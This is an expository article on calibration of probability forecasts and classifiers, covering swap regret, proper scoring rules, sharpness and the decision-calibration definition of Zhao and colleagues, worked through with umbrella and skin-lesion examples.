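# Decision calibration: defining calibration by the decisions a prediction supports

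## Predictions, decisions and the meaning of calibration

A probability forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The idea comes from weather forecasting and statistics, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to systems that attach probabilities to diagnoses, image labels or answers. Decision calibration belongs to a line of theory that considers a predictor good enough if it does not mislead the people who act on it, whatever each of them stands to lose.

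For a single yes-or-no event, the usual definition of calibration and the definition based on decisions are equivalent, by a result from the 1990s. The reasons to distinguish them are practical. Full calibration takes far too much data to check when there are many possible outcomes, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual case can satisfy it.

### From a forecast to an action

A decision problem consists of an outcome $y$, a set of actions, and a loss $\ell(a,y)$ that measures how bad action $a$ is when the outcome is $y$. For example, $y$ might be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The user sees a prediction $p$ and then chooses an action before knowing the outcome. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of healthcare providers who buy the same skin-disease classifier but offer different treatments, so each has its own loss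 and none matches the loss used in training. Economists usually write payoffs to be maximised instead of losses, which changes only the sign.

A user who trusts the prediction picks the action with the lowest expected loss, taking $p$ as the true probability. This is the best response:

$$a^*(p) = \arg\min_a \; \big[\, p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0) \,\big].$$

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being without one in the rain. If the forecast probability of rain is $p$, carrying the umbrella has expected loss $0.1(1-p)$ and leaving it has expected loss $0.9p$. These are equal at $p = 0.1$, so this person takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more. Most two-action problems reduce to a threshold in this way. A convenient standard case is the cost-threshold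 user, who loses $c$ by acting, or loses 1 if they don't act and the event happens. This user acts when the forecast exceeds $c$.

All of this assumes that the prediction deserves to be taken at face value. Calibration is the classical condition for that.

### Three forecasters

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes calibration with a plot of $r$ against $p$, where $r$ is the proportion of days with rain among those on which the forecast was close to $p$. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] = p$ for every value of $p$ that the forecaster uses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) notes that a user of calibrated predictions knows how many events will occur, but not which ones. The user can then work out the total loss in advance, provided the events counted together matter equally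 to them.

Three imaginary forecasters show how much this leaves open. It rains on half of all days. Forecaster A always says 0.5. Forecaster B says 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half, and it rains at those frequencies. Forecaster C separates the days into the same two groups but says 0.4 and 0.6 instead. B and C come from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024).

| Forecaster | Forecasts | True frequencies | Calibration error (ECE) | Loss of a user who acts at 0.5 or above |
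|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A and B are calibrated, but C is not. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, $\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] - p\,\big|$. C is off by 0.2 every day, so its ECE is 0.2.

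The last column concerns a user who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 0.5 or above and loses 1 for carrying it on a dry day or going without it on a wet one. With A, this user carries the umbrella every day and is wrong half the time. With B, the user carries it on the 0.8 days, leaves it at home on the 0.2 days, and is wrong on a fifth of each. C's forecasts fall on the same sides of the threshold as B's, so they lead to the same actions and the same average loss of 0.2. Hu and Wu point out that C's miscalibration therefore doesn't increase this user's loss.

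So a calibrated forecaster can be much less useful than a miscalibrated one. Dawid already noted that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated, and he treated calibration as a minimal property. A is such a base-rate forecaster. B is sharper than A because B's predictions separate days with different frequencies of rain. C separates those days equally well but gives the wrong probabilities. Dawid mentions a suggestion, common by 1982, that users of a badly calibrated forecast should transform it before use, reading a quoted 30% as 20% if it rains on 20% of the days with that forecast. Transforming C's forecasts this way gives B's, but no transformation can make A's forecasts separate the days, because A gives the same forecast every day.

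Sharpness is not always enough to determine which of two calibrated predictors a user should prefer. Jessica Hullman (2024), writing on a statistics blog, imagines two equally well calibrated predictors of an outcome with two parts. One predicts the first part perfectly but has no information about the second, and the other does the opposite. Which one is better for a user depends on that user's loss function.

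ECE has its own weakness, which is that a tiny change in the predictions can create or remove a large error. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0. If the first prediction falls by a tiny $\varepsilon$ and the second rises by as much, the ECE jumps to $1/2 - \varepsilon$, because the two predictions are now compared separately with observed frequencies of 0 and 1. Yet the predictions have hardly changed and are, if anything, more informative. The common remedy is to group predictions into bins before measuring, but in this example the binned error is 0 with an odd number of bins and nearly 0.5 with an even number. A large ECE does mean that some user could do noticeably better than by taking the predictions at face value, but this need not be true of every user, and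 it is not true of the umbrella user with C.

### Regret, and what calibration guarantees

To say that a forecast misled someone, one needs a standard for what they could have done instead. Regret supplies it: the loss a user incurred, minus the loss some simple alternative would have brought. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, set out the main versions. External regret compares the user with the best single action, taken every time:

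$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a^*(p),y)] - \min_b \mathbb{E}[\ell(b,y)].$$

Swap regret compares the user with the best rule $\sigma$ that replaces each action, wherever it occurred, with another:

$$\max_\sigma \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*(p),y) - \ell(\sigma(a^*(p)),y)\big].$$

Blum and Mansour's example of a rule for swapping actions is "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". A rule can also replace every action with the same fixed action, so swap regret is never below external regret.

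The umbrella user has no swap regret with A, B or C. With A, leaving the umbrella at home every day would also have led to a loss of 0.5. With B, any change of action makes things worse; *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. With C, no user with only two actions has any swap regret. A user whose threshold lies between the two forecasts acts on the right days. A user with a threshold below 0.4 always acts, and since it rains half the time, never acting would have been worse. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a threshold above 0.6.

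This changes if the umbrella user has a third action, wearing a raincoat, with a loss of 0.3 on a dry day and 0.5 on a wet one. At a forecast of 0.4, the expected losses are 0.4 for going without protection, 0.6 for the umbrella and 0.38 for the coat, so the user wears the coat. At 0.6, the umbrella is best, with an expected loss of 0.4 against 0.42 for the coat. But it rains on only a fifth of the coat days, so the coat's average loss on those days is 0.34, while going without protection would have given 0.2. Going without protection whenever the user wore the coat would therefore reduce the loss by 0.14 on half the days, or 0.07 a day on average. External regret doesn't reveal this mistake, because the user's average loss of 0.27 is already lower than the 0.40 from the best single action, wearing the coat every day.

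Predictions are calibrated exactly when no user who trusts them has swap regret. Researchers credit this general result to the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra, but Bairaktari and colleagues cite work from 1997, while Hu and Wu cite a 1999 paper, *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*. The proof is short in both directions.

Suppose the predictions are calibrated, and consider all the days on which a user chose some action $a$. Among the days with forecast $q$, the event happened with frequency $q$, and the user chose $a$ because it has the lowest expected loss when the probability is $q$. No other action would have had a lower average loss on those days. The same holds for every other forecast that led to $a$, so replacing $a$ with another action on all the days would not have lowered the user's average loss.

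Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, give this argument a geometric form. The beliefs under which $a$ is a best response form a convex set, so $a$ is also a best response to any average of them. If forecasts are calibrated, the outcome frequencies on the days when the user chose $a$ are such an average. In the repeated games they study, when each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and best-responds to them, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by swapping one recommended action for another.

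For the converse, it is enough to find one user whom every miscalibrated predictor would harm. Gopalan and Hu use someone whose action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and whose loss is $(a-y)^2$. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability minimizes expected loss, so this user's best response is to repeat the forecast. Each forecast then leads to a different action, and a swap rule can correct each action separately by moving it to the observed frequency. This reduces the average loss by the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. For C, the loss falls by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, from 0.20 to 0.16. The reduction is zero only if every gap is zero, meaning that the predictor is calibrated.

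The theorem needs to cover every user, because the two-action users above could never have revealed C's miscalibration. Swap regret also does not capture some of their real losses. A cost-threshold user with $c = 0.3$ who follows C's forecasts acts every day and loses 0.3. With B's forecasts, the same user would act only on the 0.8 days and lose 0.25. No swap rule can recover the difference, because the user took the same action on both kinds of day under C and the rule has to treat them alike.

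The guarantee also requires that a user's action depend on the forecast alone, with a fixed rule for ties. Foster and Vohra show why with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player always forecasts a 50% chance that the other will play heads, which makes heads and tails equally good replies, and both break the tie by playing heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. The forecasts are calibrated, but the player who wants the coins to differ loses every round and would have won every round by swapping heads and tails.

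### More than two outcomes

A classifier that sorts images into 1,000 categories outputs a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. Full calibration extends directly to such lists. It means that, for every list $q$, the classes occur with the frequencies in $q$ among the cases given that list. With several classes, full calibration is also called distribution calibration or canonical calibration. The theorem still applies, so a user with any loss can trust fully calibrated predictions.

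Most practical work settles for less. Classwise calibration takes one class at a time: among the images given a 0.2 probability of showing a cat, a fifth show a cat, whatever the other probabilities were. Confidence calibration looks only at the top answer and requires it to be right as often as its stated probability. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, object that guarantees like these break down once someone uses the predictions for a further purpose. Their example is a user who adds the probabilities of cat and dog to find out whether an image shows an animal. Numbers make the failure plain. Suppose there are four classes and two equally common kinds of image:

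| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, predicted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| First kind, true frequency | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Second kind, predicted | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second kind, true frequency | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each class is calibrated on its own. For example, cat always gets a probability of 0.2, and a fifth of the images show cats. The top answers are right as often as stated, so the predictions also pass confidence calibration. But the predicted probabilities of an animal are swapped between the two halves of the images, so a user who acts when that probability exceeds 0.6 will act on the wrong half.

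Full calibration rules this out but requires more data. Checking it directly means examining each possible list of probabilities separately, and Zhao and colleagues note that the number of distinct lists may grow exponentially with the number of classes. For example, if 100 classes are split into 50 pairs with equal total probability, and the predictor favours one member of each pair by three to one, there are $2^{50}$ possible predictions, about a thousand trillion.

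Gopalan and colleagues prove that any test needs a number of samples exponential in the number of classes, even just to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated. They compare two cases with the same huge set of possible predictions, all equally likely. In the first, the true class is drawn afresh from the predicted probabilities each time a prediction comes up, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the second, the class is drawn only the first time a prediction comes up and stays the same whenever that prediction recurs. The predictor is then far from calibrated, because each prediction spreads probability over several classes when only one ever occurs. Until some prediction appears twice, the data from the two cases look the same. By the birthday paradox, the first repeat comes after roughly the square root of the number of possible predictions. For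 the 50 pairs, that means tens of millions of labelled examples, and the number doubles with every four classes added.

Whether multiclass calibration needs exponentially many samples depends on how one measures the error. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* (2025) proposes a family of definitions between one known to need exponentially many samples and a weaker one that needs only polynomially many because it tolerates more error. Decision calibration instead keeps the guarantee strong but limits the users it covers.

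Forecaster A always predicts the overall class frequencies, so there is only one list of probabilities to check. Gopalan and Hu observe that this predictor does well on every calibration measure in their survey. Algorithms that repair a given predictor commonly guard against this trivial answer by forbidding any rise in squared loss. Varied forecasts can also be calibrated without reflecting any knowledge of the weather. Foster and Vohra describe a randomised method that uses only past outcomes and becomes calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events.

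For any definition meant to replace full calibration, we therefore need to know what it guarantees, to which users, and whether forecaster A would satisfy it.

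## Scoring rules: judging forecasts by their average value to many users

Meteorologists have long compared rain forecasters by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, averaged over all days. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Unlike calibration, which a forecaster either meets or fails, a score ranks forecasters. For yes-or-no events, this ranking is exactly the ranking by average loss across many users with different costs.

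### Why stating the true probability is optimal

Suppose that it will rain with probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecast does not affect $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only if $p=q$. With a true probability of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while forecasts of 0.6 and 1 both have 0.20. Forecasters who don't know the true probability can replace $q$ with their own belief, so they expect to score best by reporting that belief.

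A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to 1952. Another common strictly proper rule is the log score, which gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't.

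Some natural penalties are not proper. With absolute error $|p-y|$ and a true probability of 0.8, the expected penalty is $0.8-0.6p$, which is smallest at $p=1$ rather than at $p=0.8$. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total of 1.

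The error rate, which is how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of 0.5, is proper but not strictly proper. For example, it gives C and B the same score.

### The crowd behind the squared error

Recall the cost-threshold user, who loses $c$ by acting, or 1 if it rains and they didn't act. Imagine a crowd of such users in which every $c$ between 0 and 1 is equally common. When the forecast is $p$, the users with $c$ below $p$ act and pay their costs. The remaining share, $1-p$, do nothing and lose 1 each if it rains. The average loss is

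$$\int_0^p c\,dc + (1-p)\,y \;=\; \frac{p^2}{2} + (1-p)\,y \;=\; \frac{(p-y)^2}{2} + \frac{y}{2}.$$

The last step uses $y^2=y$, which holds because $y$ is 0 or 1. The term $y/2$ doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster with a lower squared error always has a lower average loss over the crowd. In the running example it rains on half the days, so this term averages 0.25.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Average loss of the crowd | User with $c=0.3$ | User with $c=0.5$ | User with $c=0.7$ |
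|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

C does better than A even though C is miscalibrated and A is not, and no one in the crowd loses by switching from A to C. Users with $c$ below 0.4 act every day under both forecasters, and users with $c$ of 0.6 or more never act under either. Between those values, A's constant forecast leads each user to do the same thing every day, while C's forecasts lead them to act only on the rainier days, which saves them between 0.10 and 0.15 a day. C's miscalibration does harm only in comparison with B, and only to users with $c$ between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8.

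### Every proper score has its own crowd

The squared error is one case of a general result, which builds on the fact that any decision between two actions can be described by a threshold and a stake. In Levinstein's example, Alice loses 1 if she has an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if it rains and she doesn't have it, and nothing otherwise. She loses at least 1 when it rains whatever she does, so that loss doesn't affect her choice. Setting it aside, she loses 2 for carrying the umbrella needlessly and 3 for lacking it in the rain. She should therefore carry it when the probability of rain exceeds $2/5$, and the stake is $2+3=5$.

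Decisions with more actions are sums of such problems. Write $\ell_c(p,y)$ for the loss of a cost-threshold user who follows forecast $p$. The user who could also wear a raincoat goes without protection at forecasts below 0.375, wears the coat up to about 0.583, and takes the umbrella above that. For any forecast and outcome, this user's loss is exactly

$$0.8\,\ell_{0.375}(p,y) + 1.2\,\ell_{0.583}(p,y) - y.$$

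Adding more actions adds more thresholds, and a smooth score such as the squared error spreads its weight over all of them. In general, every bounded proper score for a yes-or-no event has the form

$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 \ell_c(p,y)\,w(c)\,dc + (\text{terms that do not depend on } p), \qquad w(c)\ge 0,$$

where the weights may also include lumps at single thresholds, as they do for the raincoat user. The converse is easier to see. The true probability is the best forecast for each threshold user, so it is also the best forecast for any weighted mixture of them.

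Schervish proved the result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier form to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, gives a version that needs no continuity or derivatives. It builds each score from step functions that amount to simple bets. One such bet wins 1 if it rains and loses $a/(1-a)$ if it doesn't, so a person should take it only if the probability of rain is at least $a$. Pruss also shows that any reward for rainy days that never falls as the forecast rises can be part of a proper score, but that this choice fixes the reward for dry days, apart from constants and the value at a forecast of exactly 1.

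If a user always takes the best response to the forecast, their loss is a proper score, however many actions they have, so the result applies to it. This means that when one forecaster's loss is at least as low as another's at every threshold, no such user does better with the second forecaster. C is therefore at least as good as A for everyone whose decision depends on whether it rains. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend plotting the loss at each threshold in a Murphy diagram, which shows whether one forecaster is better at every threshold.

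### What the weights mean

If neither forecaster is better at every threshold, which one scores better overall can depend on the scoring rule. Levinstein interprets the weight $w(c)$ as the chance of facing a decision with threshold $c$, multiplied by the expected stakes. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, which suits someone who will have the chance to buy a bet that pays \$2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between \$0 and \$2.

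The log score weights each threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5. The score is unbounded, but the formula works for it if one leaves out the loss that a user could not have avoided. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the formula numerically in a simulated betting game. For every forecasting rule in the game, the weighted total of the extra losses across all thresholds matched the shortfall in log score to four decimal places.

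Levinstein doubts that any standard score fits a real person exactly. A 1% chance that one's house will burn down calls for a different insurance decision than a 0.01% chance, and the log score gives weight to such differences. But it also gives weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which wouldn't affect what most people do. For rain, Levinstein prefers the spherical score, which gives most weight to thresholds near 0.5, because few decisions about umbrellas or picnics depend on whether the chance of rain is above 5%. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) also matches the weights to the intended use, with a spike for a single application and a smooth curve for a range of applications.

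Dimitriadis and colleagues show how much the choice of score can matter by comparing 17 systems that forecast large solar flares a day ahead. The comparison covers 431 days, 3.5% of which had such a flare. The best system by squared error issues only forecasts of 0 and 1. Its log score is infinite because it gave zero probability at least once to something that then happened. Under the log score, most of the systems do worse than a constant forecast of 3.5%, although nobody could have known that exact figure in advance. So an uninformative forecaster can beat informed rivals if the score puts enough weight on extreme thresholds. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found the value judgment behind the log score unacceptable for this reason.

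The AUC, a popular measure in medicine and machine learning, is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. For a calibrated classifier, it too corresponds to a mixture of threshold problems, but nobody chose the weights, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the implied spread of costs as undesirable. Dimitriadis and colleagues add that the weights depend on the forecasts being evaluated, so two forecasters are judged by different mixes of users. They cite the statistician David Hand, who called this dependence absurd.

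### Splitting the squared error

A forecaster can have a high squared error because the stated probabilities are wrong or because they carry little information. To separate the two, group the days by forecast and let $r$ be the frequency of rain among the days with forecast $p$. By the formula for the expected squared error, with $r$ in place of $q$, the average error in the group is $(p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$. Over all groups, $r(1-r)$ averages to the variance of the outcome minus the variance of $r$. This gives the split that Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, take over from meteorology:

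$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{outcome variance}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(r)}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-r)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

| Forecaster | Outcome variance | Sharpness | Miscalibration | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

C gains 0.09 over A by separating the days and loses 0.04 by misstating the frequencies. A forecaster with no information can do no better than A's 0.25. Meteorologists therefore often rescale scores so that a base-rate forecaster gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, which gives B 0.36 and C 0.20. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally not proper, even when the original score is, though for the rescaled Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

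The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended the split to all proper scores in the early 1980s, calling its two parts calibration and refinement. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) retells their example of two calibrated forecasters. One is the same as A and is the least refined possible, while the other says 0 or 1, is always right, and is the most refined possible. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could use only the first one's forecasts and random draws to produce forecasts with the same track record as the second's. Anyone who has the more refined forecasts can then do at least as well in any decision.

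Masnadi-Shirazi argues that refinement reflects a forecaster's data rather than their skill. Suppose two forecasters see the same air-pressure reading, after which it rains 70% of the time. If one says 0.7 and the other says 1, the second is miscalibrated but no more refined. To improve on 0.7, a forecaster needs different data. But the argument assumes that different readings always lead to different forecasts. One forecaster could have the same readings as another and ignore them, so low refinement can also mean that a forecaster failed to use good data.

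### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

In the 2000s, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and several colleagues proposed the influential rule that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They defined sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, this agrees with the variance of $r$, because $r$ and $p$ are equal. A calibrated forecaster's squared error is the outcome variance minus sharpness, so among calibrated forecasters the sharpest has the lowest error. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that if two forecasters are calibrated and one is sharper throughout, in a sense they make precise, the sharper one has the lower loss at every threshold.

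The rule can fail for quantities such as rainfall in millimetres or inflation, for which a forecast is a whole distribution. A common test for such forecasts is probabilistic calibration, which requires that, over all forecasts taken together, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% point a tenth of the time, below its 20% point a fifth of the time, and so on. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster cannot be sharper than an ideal one who knows the true distribution. In *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, Pal (2009) offered a proof for forecasters who pass this test, with variance as the measure of spread, but refuted the result with a counterexample in 2010.

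*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) reproduces the counterexample. On odd days, the forecast is an exponential distribution with mean 1, but the true amount is distributed like the larger of two independent draws from it. On even days, the forecast is an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, but the true amount is distributed like the smaller of two independent draws from it. The forecasts are too low on odd days and too high on even days, and these errors cancel exactly in the test, so the forecaster passes despite being wrong every day. The forecasts are also sharper than the ideal forecaster's, with an average variance of 0.625 against 0.656 for the true distributions.

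Machete also describes a cruder test that only compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall distribution of outcomes. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each day, a forecaster picks a tenth of that range at random and declares that the outcome will lie inside it. This forecaster passes the test in the long run, despite being wrong nine times out of ten.

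The principle holds under a stricter form of calibration. Pohle (2020) reports in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for fully calibrated forecasts. Tsyplakov nevertheless doubted that the principle was useful in practice, because it does not cover forecasts that are even slightly miscalibrated.

This gap is serious because someone who insists on calibration first must choose A over C, although no user is better off with A. Pohle sees the same conflict when forecasters obtain new but noisy information. In one example, a quantity is the sum of a signal and an unpredictable part, each with variance 1. A forecaster who always states the mean is calibrated and has a squared error of 2. One who observes the signal with an error of variance 1/2, and reports the reading without adjusting it, is miscalibrated but has a squared error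 of 1.5. Pohle therefore proposes that forecasters pursue information and calibration together, weighing them as a proper score does, instead of treating calibration as a precondition.

### What a single total leaves out

A forecaster can be better on average across many users but worse for a particular user. Dimitriadis and colleagues construct two calibrated forecasters, D and E, for a place where the true probability of rain is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. D states the probability exactly when it is below 1/4 or above 3/4, and otherwise says 1/2. E states it exactly in the middle range, but says 1/8 whenever it is below 1/4 and 7/8 whenever it is above 3/4. E has the lower squared error, at 0.169 against 0.177, but a user with $c=0.1$ should choose D. E's exact forecasts in the middle range don't help this user, who would act on those days with either forecaster. And because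 E's forecasts never fall below 0.1, the user would act every day, including days when D would have shown that acting wasn't worth it.

The total also does not show what is wrong with a forecaster. C, who is too cautious, has a squared error of 0.20. So does an overconfident forecaster who sees the same two groups of days but says 0 and 1, and so does a calibrated forecaster who says about 0.28 and 0.72. Adjusting the stated probabilities would reduce the error of the first two to 0.16, but the calibrated forecaster could improve only by finding better information.

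Real forecasts have the same ambiguity. Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse day-ahead forecasts of a more common class of solar flare for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of this class occurred on 30.3% of those days. Three of the forecasts come from the US weather agency NOAA, the Korean Space Weather Agency (ASSA) and Trinity College Dublin (MCSTAT).

| Forecast | Squared error | Sharpness | Miscalibration | Log score |
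|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.006 | 0.449 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | 0.035 | 0.007 | infinite |
| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.587 |
| Constant 30.3% | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | 0.614 |

ASSA and MCSTAT have similar squared errors, but ASSA is well calibrated and poor at distinguishing days with the event from days without it, while MCSTAT distinguishes them better but is miscalibrated. MCSTAT has the lower loss for users with thresholds up to about 0.30, and ASSA for those with thresholds above 0.50. Recalibration would reduce MCSTAT's squared error to about 0.16 and ASSA's only to about 0.18, which reverses their order. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the recalibration is tested on the same 577 days used to fit it.

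The threshold result covers only yes-or-no events. Proper scores also exist for three or more possible outcomes, but no comparably simple family of users generates all of them. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) points to the mathematical reason. With three or more outcomes, the basic scores, which cannot be split into simpler ones, are so numerous that they come arbitrarily close to every proper score, so breaking a score down into them simplifies nothing. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) report a related failure in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*. Algorithms for yes-or-no events can rely on a small set of scores that approximates all proper ones, but the natural extension of this tool to more outcomes provably fails.

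## Decision calibration: a skin-lesion classifier and the clinics that use it

A clinic sends a photograph of a skin lesion to a commercial classifier and receives seven probabilities, one for each type of lesion, which it uses to decide on treatment. The company sells the same predictions to many clinics without knowing their loss functions. A low squared error doesn't guarantee that the predictions will serve any particular clinic well. Full calibration would protect every clinic, but checking it takes too much data. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration as a guarantee such a company could offer. It protects every clinic whose loss function belongs to a specified class.

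### The definition and its two promises

Suppose that a clinic has a rule for turning each list of probabilities $p$ into an action. It can work out in advance what the rule should cost by pretending that each patient's diagnosis $\tilde y$ is a random draw from that patient's list. This gives a simulated loss, while the real loss depends on the true diagnosis $y$. A predictor is decision calibrated for a class of losses $\mathcal{L}$ if the two agree on average:

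$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*_{\ell'}(p),\tilde y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*_{\ell'}(p),y)\big] \quad \text{for all } \ell,\ell' \in \mathcal{L} \text{ with the same actions.}$$

Here $a^*_{\ell'}(p)$ is the best response of a user with loss $\ell'$. Because $\ell$ and $\ell'$ can differ, each clinic must be able to calculate its loss under its own best response and under that of any other clinic in the class. The definition is a special case of outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the predictions.

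Setting $\ell' = \ell$ gives the first guarantee, accurate loss estimation, so users who trust the predictions know their average loss in advance. This is useful because true outcomes often arrive late or never. A hospital may be unable to follow up all its patients, but it can calculate the simulated loss from the photographs alone.

The second promise is that no user in the class would do better by acting on another user's loss. It follows from using the definition twice:

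$$\text{real loss of } a^*_\ell \;=\; \text{simulated loss of } a^*_\ell \;\le\; \text{simulated loss of } a^*_{\ell'} \;=\; \text{real loss of } a^*_{\ell'}.$$

All four terms use the clinic's own loss $\ell$. The inequality holds because, for every list, $a^*_\ell$ has the lowest expected loss when the list is taken as true. Zhao and colleagues first called this guarantee "no regret" and renamed it "Bayes decision optimality" in the published version. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets".

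With forecaster C, a user can have no regret and still misestimate the loss. C says 0.4 on days when it rains 20% of the time and 0.6 on days when it rains 80% of the time. The user who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above expects to be wrong on 40% of days with either forecast, so the expected loss is 0.4, but the actual loss is 0.2. No other rule based on C's forecasts would do better, so this user has no regret, even though the estimate is twice the actual loss. If an overconfident forecaster said 0 and 1 on the same days, the user would expect no loss but lose 0.2.

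The reverse can happen too. In a rainier place, forecaster F predicts 0.3 on half the days, when it rains 60% of the time, and 0.7 on the other half, when it always rains. The same umbrella user expects a loss of 0.3 every day. The actual loss averages 0.6 on the first kind of day and 0 on the second, so the overall average is also 0.3. Yet carrying the umbrella every day would have reduced the loss to 0.2. F fails the definition if the class also includes someone who carries an umbrella at any forecast above 0.2, because copying this rule would give the first user a simulated loss of 0.5 but a real loss of 0.2. Users therefore need correct loss estimates for the alternative rules as well as their own.

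The company would choose a class of losses and advertise it, and each clinic would check whether its loss is in that class.

### Which users the older definitions protect

Zhao and colleagues show that the common definitions of calibration are all decision calibration for particular classes of losses. For confidence calibration, the losses are those of users who either name a type of lesion, losing 1 if wrong, or say "I don't know" and lose a fixed amount $\beta$. The user's best choice is to answer when the top probability exceeds $1-\beta$. The simulated and real losses differ only by the average gap between the top probability and the actual accuracy over the cases above that cut-off. If the gap averages to zero above every cut-off, it also averages to zero between any two cut-offs, however close together. So at each level of confidence, the top answer must be right as often as stated,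 which is the definition of confidence calibration.

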